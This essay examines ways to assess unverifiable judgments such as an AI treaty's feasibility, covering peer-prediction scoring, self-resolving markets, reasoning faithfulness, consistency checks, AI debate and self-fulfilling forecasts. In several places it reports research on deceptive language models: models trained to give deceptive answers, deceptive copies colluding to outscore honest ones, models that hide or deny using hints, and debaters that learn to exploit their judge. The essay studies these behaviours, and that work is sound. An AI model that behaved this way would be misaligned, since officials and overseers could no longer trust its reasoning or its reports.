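Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards people for answers that help to predict someone else's. Suppose analysts start out thinking that a treaty has a 50% chance of being achievable. If it is achievable, 40% of those who study the evidence will find it encouraging, and if it isn't, 10% will. An analyst who finds the evidence encouraging should raise her estimate that the treaty is achievable to 80%, and should expect a second analyst to be encouraged with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 34%. A discouraged analyst should lower her estimate to 40% and expect the second to be encouraged with probability 22%.

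The organizer asks the analyst only for a verdict and does this calculation for them. The organizer converts "feasible" into a 34% forecast that the second analyst will also say "feasible", and "infeasible" into a 22% forecast that the second analyst will say "feasible". Once the second analyst answers, the organizer gives the forecast a Brier score, where lower is better. An encouraged analyst expects a score of 0.224 from the honest answer and 0.239 from the dishonest one. A discouraged analyst expects 0.172 and 0.186. Honesty gives the better expected score in both cases, as long as the second analyst is honest too.

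But suppose all the analysts agree to say "infeasible" whatever they find. Each then scores 0.22² = 0.048, far better than the average of 0.185 from honest answers. According to Lehmann, online workers who repeatedly played a simple game of this kind in a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues soon discovered such strategies, while a comparison group on fixed pay was more truthful. Collusion was easy in this game and honesty took no effort, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem for harder tasks, but it shows that a reward meant to encourage honesty can reduce it.

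An organizer also rarely knows the 40%, 10% and even odds that the calculation requires. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum of 2004 gets around this by asking two questions: what is your answer, and what share of respondents will give each answer? A respondent who chose answer k then scores

score = log(xₖ / ȳₖ) + w × Σ xⱼ log(yⱼ / xⱼ), summed over all answers j.

Here xₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term is therefore positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The second term, where yⱼ is this respondent's own prediction for answer j, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The weight w, which must be positive, sets how much predictions count.

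Suppose 40% of respondents call the treaty feasible, but on average they predicted that 25% would. With natural logarithms, everyone who answered "feasible" gets log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and everyone who answered "infeasible" gets log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. "Feasible" is the minority answer, but it scores higher because it is surprisingly popular. If w is 1, a respondent who personally predicted 25% and 75% also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction.

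Honesty is rewarded because people's own opinions are evidence of what others think. In the earlier example, encouraged analysts expect 34% of their colleagues to answer "feasible", while discouraged analysts expect only 22% to. An encouraged analyst therefore expects "feasible" to be more common than the average prediction, and a discouraged analyst expects the same of "infeasible".

Prelec's proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. It assumes many respondents who start from the same beliefs, interpret the same evidence in the same way, and care only about their expected score. Lehmann notes that respondents in published datasets often start from very different beliefs. In one study of energy prices, experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11–25%, or by more than 50%, got high scores, while those who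 predicted 26–50% got negative ones. These scores are hard to justify, because 26–50% lies between the two ranges that scored well.

In most experiments, researchers told respondents that honest answers would earn the most but did not explain why, so they tested this assurance rather than the formula. The assurance works well. In one study, people said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity when the question was hypothetical, but gave 44% when the donation was real. When people were told about the truth serum before answering the hypothetical question, they said 47%. The assurance may have had this effect with any formula behind it. It is of little help with an AI model trained on the scores, because training would favor whatever answers raise the score, honest or not.

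### Is the surprisingly popular answer usually right?

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) turned the idea into a rule that chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no and expected to be outnumbered. "No" was therefore more popular than predicted, so the rule chose it.

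The same logic applies to the treaty example. If 40% of analysts would call the treaty feasible when it is achievable, and 10% would when it is not, most will answer "infeasible" either way. The analysts don't know which case they are in, so their predictions of the share answering "feasible" should fall between 10% and 40%. An actual share of 40% would exceed those predictions and so point to an achievable treaty.

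Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions with known answers, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The questions about art prices are the closest to political feasibility, because art professionals all know that expensive works are rare, just as political analysts all know that arms-control treaties are rare. A majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. When shown a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about 25% of the professionals voted for it.

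The rule has been less impressive at predicting future events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, applied it to football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. According to Lehmann, it did not do much better than simpler methods, though the respondents were barely better than chance, so they had little knowledge for any method to extract.

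The rule can also fail if people misjudge their colleagues for reasons unrelated to the question. Suppose the most quoted China specialists are unusually gloomy, so everyone underestimates how many of their peers are optimistic. "Feasible" will then be surprisingly popular whether or not the treaty is achievable. As Prelec and colleagues acknowledge, the rule can only find the answer that best fits the respondents' evidence, which may be misleading.

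### Borrowing a related or a later answer

Choice-matching, another method in Lehmann's review, pairs a question that will never resolve with one that will. Analysts could say whether a treaty is feasible and also forecast whether either government will admit foreign inspectors to a data center by 2028. Each analyst's pay would depend partly on the score of their own inspection forecast and partly on the average forecast score of everyone who gave the same answer about the treaty. An analyst who thinks the treaty is feasible would expect others who think so to make better inspection forecasts, and would want to join their group by giving the same answer.

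This works only if respondents believe that the two answers are positively related. A study in Warsaw paired people's willingness to pay for solar panels with their donations to reforestation. Only 54% of people surveyed thought the two were positively related, and 25% thought they were negatively related.

A self-resolving market borrows its answer from a later forecaster. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, people arrive one at a time, see all previous forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability. If that probability is 5%, the market will collect 20 forecasts on average. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else earns

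payment = r × log(q/p) + (1 − r) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)],

where p is the previous forecast, q is the person's own and r is the final one. Someone who moves the treaty forecast from 20% to 40% earns 0.20 if the market closes at 50% and loses 0.14 if it closes at 15%.

The final forecast can stand in for the true answer because the person making it has seen everyone else's forecasts and has some information of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the participants start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly, and have information that is independent conditional on the true answer. Analysts who rely on the same briefing don't meet the last condition.

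Experiments have tested only simpler versions. Lehmann describes an experiment in which people estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and a self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have realized how their market differed. In a smaller experiment with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one.

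Deferred grading would extend the same idea. Today's advisers, human or AI, would record their judgments about the treaty, and years later an AI system that people have better reason to trust would grade them. The grader might have archives, memoirs and records of later negotiations that are unavailable in 2026. If those records showed that Beijing had been ready to accept inspections in 2027, the grader could credit an adviser who had said so. An organizer could have only some of the judgments graded, because advisers who don't know which ones will be selected have a reason to take care over all of them.

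The grader would still see only one history, so its grade would be a better-informed judgment of feasibility rather than an observed outcome. An adviser would have to predict the grader's opinion, including any bias the grader inherits from its training data, which might contain the advice being graded. A person may work harder now for a bonus in 2035, but a developer cannot train a model this year on grades that don't exist yet.

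Researchers could test part of the idea now by asking current models to grade older forecasts on questions that have since resolved, using only evidence from before the outcome. It would be encouraging if the grades matched the forecasts' Brier scores, as long as the outcomes were not in the models' training data.

### Training language models without an answer key

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have used peer prediction to train and evaluate language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, the predictor, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The model whose answer served as the clue earns

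score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

If the clue raises the probability of the other answer from 10% to 20%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often predict other people's mistakes, but someone who doesn't understand it cannot predict the right answer.

The team first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 50,000 deceptive answers. The model became much less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge was about fifty times larger than the predictor.

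Weak predictors also helped detect deception. Direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor has to rely on the clue, so a misleading clue harms its prediction more and gets a lower score.

A stronger predictor can make the scores worse. When Qiu and colleagues compared scores with the correctness of individual answers, the correlation was 0.19 with a predictor of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of seven billion, so with the larger one, wrong answers tended to score higher. They recommend choosing the predictor by trying several on questions with known answers. The developer would then have to hope that the predictor that did best on those questions also worked for judgments about the treaty.

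The results by subject give little reason for such hope. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues think the method may work better in the sciences because the models start from more similar beliefs there. Questions of political feasibility are probably closer to those in the humanities. The models tested are old and mostly small, and newer ones could behave differently.

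### Collusion, shared bias and identical copies

Some methods withstand coordination among respondents better than others, but none can fully correct a bias that everyone shares. The table shows how each method performs when respondents agree on an answer in advance, when they share a bias, and when they are all copies of one AI model that answer identically.

| Method | Agreed answer | Shared bias | Identical copies |
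|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | Earns the full reward | Earns a reward | Earn the full reward whatever they say |
| Original peer prediction | Can earn more than honesty | Earns a reward | Can earn more than honest individuals |
| Bayesian truth serum | Earns zero if everyone also predicts unanimity | Earns a reward if the biased answer is more common than predicted | Earn zero if they also predict unanimity |
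| Self-resolving market | Earns zero for repeating the starting forecast, but can pay for an agreed move | Earns a reward if the final forecaster shares it | Only the first to move the forecast earns anything |
| Deferred grading | Earns a reward only if the grader agrees | Earns a reward if the grader shares it | Earn a reward only if the grader agrees |

A zero score gives only limited protection against collusion. When w is 1, the truth serum's scores always average zero, so a group loses nothing overall by colluding. In a self-resolving market, a group could agree to have its first member raise the forecast from 20% to 90% and everyone else repeat 90%. The first member would earn 1.15 to share with the others, and the last few would lose nothing by joining in because their fee is fixed.

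Karger and colleagues would counter collusion by keeping team members anonymous, monitoring their reasoning and adding more teams. These precautions suit people, who have to communicate to coordinate, but copies of one AI model can reach the same wrong answer without communicating. Using models from different companies helps only partly, because their errors are also correlated.

Qiu and colleagues tested groups in which many of the models were deceptive. With four copies of Llama and a seven-billion-parameter predictor, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a predictor about twenty times smaller, the honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The team's proofs cover a single model deceiving alone, not several colluding.

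Shared bias is the harder problem because the respondents may be sincere. If they have all learned from the same histories that great powers never accept inspections, their answers and their predictions of one another's answers will be the same whether or not Beijing would accept inspections. Any formula that uses only those reports will therefore give the same scores in both cases. Only evidence from outside the group can distinguish the two cases, such as the judgment of a better-informed grader or a related question whose answer becomes known.

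Lehmann concludes that there is still too little evidence for these methods to recommend them for policy or business, and that many of them are too complicated for respondents to understand. An official who wants to try one on the treaty could have the same forecasters answer both kinds of question, using reciprocal scoring for those that will never resolve and Brier scores for those that will. The Brier scores would show whether a team was careless or biased about inspections and ratification. But forecasters can usually tell which questions will resolve, so a good score on those would not prove that they had been equally careful with the rest.

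## What do stated reasons and consistency show?

An official who cannot score a judgment about the treaty can still check the argument for it. Suppose an AI model advises that the treaty is infeasible because the United States and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and have still not ratified it. The official can confirm that these facts are true and see that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the two governments might want an AI treaty more than they wanted a test ban. Checking whether the test ban led the model to its answer is much harder. If the official's question began "Given how unrealistic this treaty is", that wording may have led to the answer, and the model may have found the precedent afterwards to support it.

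Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness matters for feasibility judgments in a way it doesn't for mathematical proofs, where anyone can check every step. Facts rarely settle a feasibility judgment, and the reader has to decide how much each one should count. If a model cites a precedent because it compared several and found that one the most telling, the reader learns something from its conclusion. If the model started from the conclusion and looked for support, it could probably have found an equally good precedent for the opposite view.

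### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for this text to be faithful. The text must determine the answer, it must include everything in the question that affected the answer, and changing the text must change the answer. A justification made up afterwards can fit the answer and still fail the last condition, because the model would have given the same answer without it.

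Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a misleading hint in a question, such as a remark that the user favors option B. If the model switches to B, a faithful explanation would mention the remark. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that used a hint to answer a question but denied seeing one.

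*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning text that models produce before answering with the answers they show users. The study gave 12 models 498 exam questions with six kinds of misleading hint, and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. Some models may have chosen the wrong answer for reasons other than the hint, in which case there was no influence to report. But an official who reads only the visible answer may get an account that differs even from the model's own reasoning.

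Some results are more favorable. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than models that don't reason first. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes a test in which researchers insert errors into the written reasoning and see whether the rest of the answer changes. The paper concludes that the influence of the written steps depends on the task's difficulty.

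*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) may be the most relevant study, because political advice can't be checked against known correct answers. It searched hiring, loan and university admission tasks for details of an application that changed a model's decision but were largely missing from its stated reasons, and it found some in the hiring task. An official could run a similar test on the treaty question by asking it many times, half the time as a supporter of the treaty and half the time as an opponent. If the estimate changes with the asker's position and the explanations never mention that position, they omit something that affected the estimate. If the estimate stays the same, the test shows only that this one detail doesn't affect it.

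Readers can look up the facts and test the steps in an AI's written reasoning, but that reasoning is weak evidence of what produced the conclusion.

### Policies with known effects

The reasoning can also be sincere and wrong. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested this with 40 policies whose effects peer-reviewed studies had measured. Some effects were what most people would expect, and others were counter-intuitive. For example, when Israeli daycare centers began fining parents who picked up their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could pay for. Four models answered a question about each policy ten times under each of five sets of instructions, for a total of 8,000 trials.

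The harder questions asked whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy. Telling the models to think step by step raised accuracy on these questions by 26.7 percentage points when the policy had the expected effect, but by only 13.8 points when the effect was counter-intuitive. Taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%, because a model that was wrong tended to give the same wrong answer each time. The models were right about the daycare fines only 39% of the time, although the study is among the best known in behavioral economics.

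Other people's opinions also swayed the models. Accuracy on the harder counter-intuitive cases fell from 70% to 41.6% when the question mentioned that some analysts thought the policy had made no difference. An official who mentions the department's view when asking about the treaty could distort the answer in the same way.

The benchmark is small, with only eight counter-intuitive cases among the harder questions. He classified the cases himself, and the three people who checked the classification agreed with one another only to a fair degree. Some of the answers are disputed, such as the finding that laws allowing people to carry concealed guns increase violent crime.

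Intuition may not explain all of the errors either. With the plain question, the models were right on 72% of all the harder cases and 70% of the counter-intuitive ones, so surprising results were not much more difficult. All of these questions asked what would have happened without the policy, and a model could identify the policy's effect correctly but fail to reverse it. Step-by-step reasoning would help with that mistake whether or not the result was surprising.

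On the harder counter-intuitive cases, GPT-5.2 was right 94.5% of the time and the older GPT-4.1 only 43.2%. Guessing would get about 33%. Newer models may have largely overcome the problem on cases like these. But He chose studies prominent enough to be in the models' training data, and there are no studies of an untried treaty's effects.

### Judging analysts on their reasoning

Governments have the same problem with human analysts. Governments that cannot wait for results often ask analysts to justify how they reached a view. Psychologists call this process accountability, as distinct from outcome accountability, where only the results count.

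In a large experiment during the 2014–15 season of the US intelligence tournaments, the organizers gave everyone the same training, then randomly assigned forecasters to be judged on their accuracy, their process, or an equal mix of the two. The process score rewarded habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as frequent updating, as well as written explanations that other forecasters rated as useful. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better, the average forecast scored 0.14 in the accuracy group, 0.15 in the mixed group and 0.165 in the process group. The gap between the accuracy and process groups grew over the season. Forecasters who were not accountable for anything did worst, at 0.205, but the organizers had not assigned them at random.

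Process accountability did make people's explanations more convincing. Readers changed their forecasts after seeing 10.6% of the process group's explanations, compared with 8.2% of the accuracy group's. When readers changed their forecasts, their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation.

Other experiments suggest that the type of task matters. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants, including the tournament, and found no overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability was better by about half a standard deviation on complex tasks, while process accountability was better by about one standard deviation on simple ones. However, results varied widely between experiments, and the classification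 of tasks is questionable because it counted inventing ideas for new products as a simple task.

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found a similar pattern within their experiments. Process accountability improved judgments when people could consider each piece of evidence separately, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on another. Another study reports its result in its title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

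The treaty is a complex question in this sense, because a Chinese offer to accept inspectors would mean something different after a serious AI accident than during a trade dispute. The evidence therefore favors outcome accountability, but that is impossible for questions that never resolve. A government could still score analysts on questions that do resolve and review their reasoning on the rest. This would copy the mixed group, which did almost as well as the group judged on accuracy alone.

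### Answers that contradict each other

A consistency check can find a mistake without any outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives talks on an AI treaty a 50% chance and gives a treaty a 60% chance if talks open. The chance of both must then be

P(talks and treaty) = P(talks) × P(treaty | talks) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

A forecaster who says 0.45 has made a mistake somewhere, and a bettor could profit from it whatever happens. The bettor sells the forecaster, for 45 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if talks open and a treaty follows. The bettor then places two bets at the forecaster's odds. The first stakes 30 cents on talks and returns 60 cents if they open. The second, arranged in advance, stakes those 60 cents on a treaty and returns $1 if one follows. Together the bets cover whatever the bettor owes on the ticket, so the bettor keeps the other 15 cents.

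The check doesn't show which answer is wrong. The forecaster could lower the last figure from 45% to 30%, raise the chance of talks to 75%, or raise the chance of a treaty given talks to 90%. If 45% was the best estimate of the three, lowering it would make the answers consistent but the forecast worse.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency and tested whether inconsistency predicts accuracy. They gave eight language models sets of related questions and compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions whose outcomes were known. They took some questions from forecasting platforms and generated others from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means that more inconsistent forecasters were less accurate.

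| Check | Requirement | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check, used in the treaty example, correlated most strongly with forecasting accuracy. One reason may be that it is harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. For comparison, the models' scores on a test of general knowledge had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with their forecasting accuracy.

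These correlations come from a small group of related models, all from 2024 or earlier, and better models may simply be both more accurate and more consistent. Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by adjusting its answers until they agreed with each other. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. Training a model to be accurate, however, seems to make it more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 forecasting questions with known answers, and its accuracy, calibration and consistency all improved.

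A set of answers can be perfectly consistent and still be far from the truth. The optimist and the pessimist from the earlier treaty example each gave a consistent set of figures. They can't both be right, but no consistency check can show which is closer to the truth. The checks work best for ruling out careless advisers. An AI model can answer hundreds of related questions about the treaty in minutes, and frequent contradictions would be a good reason to distrust it.

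### Debate before a judge

Another way to test an argument is to have someone argue against it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers while a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped this would favor the truth, because it should be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three short turns each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). Accuracy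 fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the false statement in half the sessions.

The debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so more than half of its improvement only brought it up to that level. However, the judges' confidence helped indicate whether they were right. Among those who were at least 85% confident after a debate, including some who later discussed it in groups, 75% were right. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but further discussion among the judges did not improve it.

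Debate has also helped people judge claims about a politically divisive subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested it on factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream views on the disease and from 62.0% to 69.0% among skeptics. A single AI adviser reduced the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

AI judges benefited less from debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate also failed to correct Claude Sonnet 4 when the researchers instructed it to hold a false belief about the topic. Its accuracy was 13.1% before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. Under the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

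AI judges on panels tended to follow the majority. In panels of seven copies of one model, 16.5% of judges who were right but outnumbered switched to the wrong answer during discussion, while 8.6% of those who were wrong and outnumbered switched to the right one. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so mixing models helped here too.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the treaty. Carro and colleagues cite research by Elasky and colleagues showing that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody can establish that debaters have this advantage when the treaty is untried.

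The judge's errors may also be harder to correct with evidence. If a judge thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, a debater can correct them by describing the flights. But a minister who believes that rival powers never keep agreements will discount every example of cooperation, and the debater who opposes the treaty only has to appeal to that belief. Carro and colleagues did not tell the debaters what the judges believed, but an AI model could learn a minister's views from published speeches. Their paper also cites work by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained with an AI judge became better at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge. Any training that rewards approval over correctness carries this risk.

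Debate can still bring out facts that a single adviser would omit. A model defending the treaty would have a strong incentive to answer the point about the test ban by citing the eight nuclear agreements that Washington and Moscow brought into force. The minister would then know about both, but would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

### Persuasion without truth

A persuasive argument is evidence for its conclusion only if true conclusions tend to get more persuasive arguments than false ones. Recent experiments give little reason to assume this about AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It made the models 27% more persuasive than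 simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could.

The extra facts were often wrong. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of producing so many claims.

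A later set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare. In text conversations about British policy, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI's messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

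The listeners could barely tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. An official who finds an AI's case for or against the treaty convincing has therefore learned little about whether its claims are true.

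These studies may exaggerate the danger for official advice, because the models had instructions to persuade and the listeners were paid survey participants with no staff to check claims. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That would do little to protect a minister who makes a decision the same week they receive the advice.

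The experiment with shorter messages suggests that an official could ask a model to list the few claims its conclusion most depends on, and have someone check those before reading the full argument. Hardly anyone would check all 37 claims in a conversation.

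## Can a judgment of feasibility make itself true?

A report that calls the treaty hopeless can help make it fail, so an official who has checked the report's main claims may still be unable to tell whether its conclusion was right.

The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), defining it as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true. In his main example, a rumor spreads in 1932 that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank collapses, and whoever started the rumor can point to the collapse as proof. Two nations that believe war between them is inevitable may likewise arm against each other until they fight. Forecasts can also defeat themselves. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a traffic service predicts that a road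 will be clear, so drivers switch to it and fill it up.

Merton also used history to expose a self-fulfilling belief. Many white trade unionists in the United States thought Black workers were strikebreakers by nature and kept them out of unions. With few other jobs open to them, many of the excluded workers did break strikes. Black workers virtually stopped breaking strikes in industries where unions later admitted them. Merton could make this comparison because some unions had changed their policy, but a single treaty allows no such comparison. Economists have the same difficulty with currency crises. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) quotes Paul Krugman's view that it is very hard to distinguish crises that need not have happened from those that reasonable fears made inevitable.

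### Forecasts that stay true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any forecast that carried authority. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction in advance. Suppose that supporters of a treaty relax when they hear it is likely and work harder when they hear it is unlikely, so that

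actual chance = 0.8 − 0.6 × published chance.

A published forecast of 80% then lowers the actual chance to 32%, and a forecast of 20% raises it to 68%. But a forecast of 50% produces a chance of 50%, so it is still right after everyone has reacted to it.

A forecast that stays accurate after it is published always exists if a small change in the published chance never causes a sudden jump in the actual chance. Picture a square graph with the published chance along the bottom and the actual chance up the side. The line showing how the actual chance depends on the published one runs from the left edge to the right without a break, so it must touch the diagonal from bottom left to top right, where the two chances are equal.

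Finding that point is harder. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. Reactions can also change abruptly, for example when a government joins a treaty only after enough others have. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the view that smooth reactions are so rare that the result hardly ever applies.

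Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can stay calibrated even when reactions to a forecast change abruptly, if they can choose between forecasts at random. But the resulting forecasts can be very poor. In Perdomo's example, the actual chance is one percentage point above the published figure when that figure is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.25. Announcing either 0% or 100% would score 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% or 99% of the time. Forecasters score best by pushing events to one extreme, and either extreme scores equally well.

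### Ten states and two correct forecasts

A treaty among ten states can have the same feature. Suppose two states will sign regardless, two will never sign, and six will sign only if they expect at least six others to. If a forecaster they all trust predicts two signatures, only the first two sign. If the forecaster predicts eight, each of the six expects seven others to sign, so all six join and eight states sign. Both forecasts come true. But if the forecaster predicted five, only two states would sign, and if the forecaster predicted seven, eight would sign, so those forecasts would be wrong.

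We therefore cannot use accuracy to decide which forecast is better. Across a hundred such treaties, a trusted forecaster would have a perfect record by always predicting two signatures or by always predicting eight. Anyone who prefers one forecast to the other must rely on a view about whether the treaty is worth having. The forecast of two is also a poor guide to feasibility. If feasibility depends on whether people would succeed if they tried, eight signatures were feasible even when the forecast was two.

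The optimistic forecast may need more trust than the pessimistic one to come true. Suppose the six states initially expect only two signatures, and three of them believe a forecast of eight. Five states then sign, and each of the three believers has four partners instead of the seven it expected. A forecast of two would have come true even if nobody had read it. Where governments already expect failure, pessimists can build a good record without influence or insight.

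The result reverses if the six are free riders, who sign only when they expect fewer than six others to. A forecast of two then brings eight signatures, and a forecast of eight brings two. A forecaster could still be right by naming the two committed states and four of the free riders as the six signatories. Each of those four would sign because it expected five others to, and the other two would stay out because they expected six.

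### How often people misjudge public support

These examples matter only if people often misjudge what others are willing to do and act on those beliefs. There is good evidence that they misjudge it, at least when estimating public opinion. In *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues asked 488 elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Germany what share of the public supported various policies, then compared their answers with surveys. The politicians were off by an average of 17.6 percentage points and ordinary citizens by 20.9, while random guesses would have been off by about 30. The politicians were wrong about which side the majority took 29% of the time, and most of these mistakes were about policies on which at least 60% of the public agreed.

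Studies of climate policy have found larger errors, mostly underestimates of public support. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, found that 66–80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but Americans' average estimate was only 37–43%. People close to international negotiations make similar errors. Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti (2025), in *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*, asked 191 attendees what share of people worldwide would give 1% of their income to climate action. The average guess was 37%, but the actual figure was 69%. According to Oxford University's Smith School, at least 24 of the attendees were active policy negotiators.

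Other studies found smaller gaps. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. Respondents underestimated the share of their compatriots who held pro-climate views, by amounts ranging from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers note that people generally underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones, which explains part of the error. But that habit would pull a guess about 69% towards 50%, not down to 37%. *Regional variation in social norm nudges*, a study of European Union climate goals, found that people underestimated average support by only 3–4% on a five-point scale. They mainly missed how strong the support was. While 28% completely supported the less ambitious goals, only 9% thought others did.

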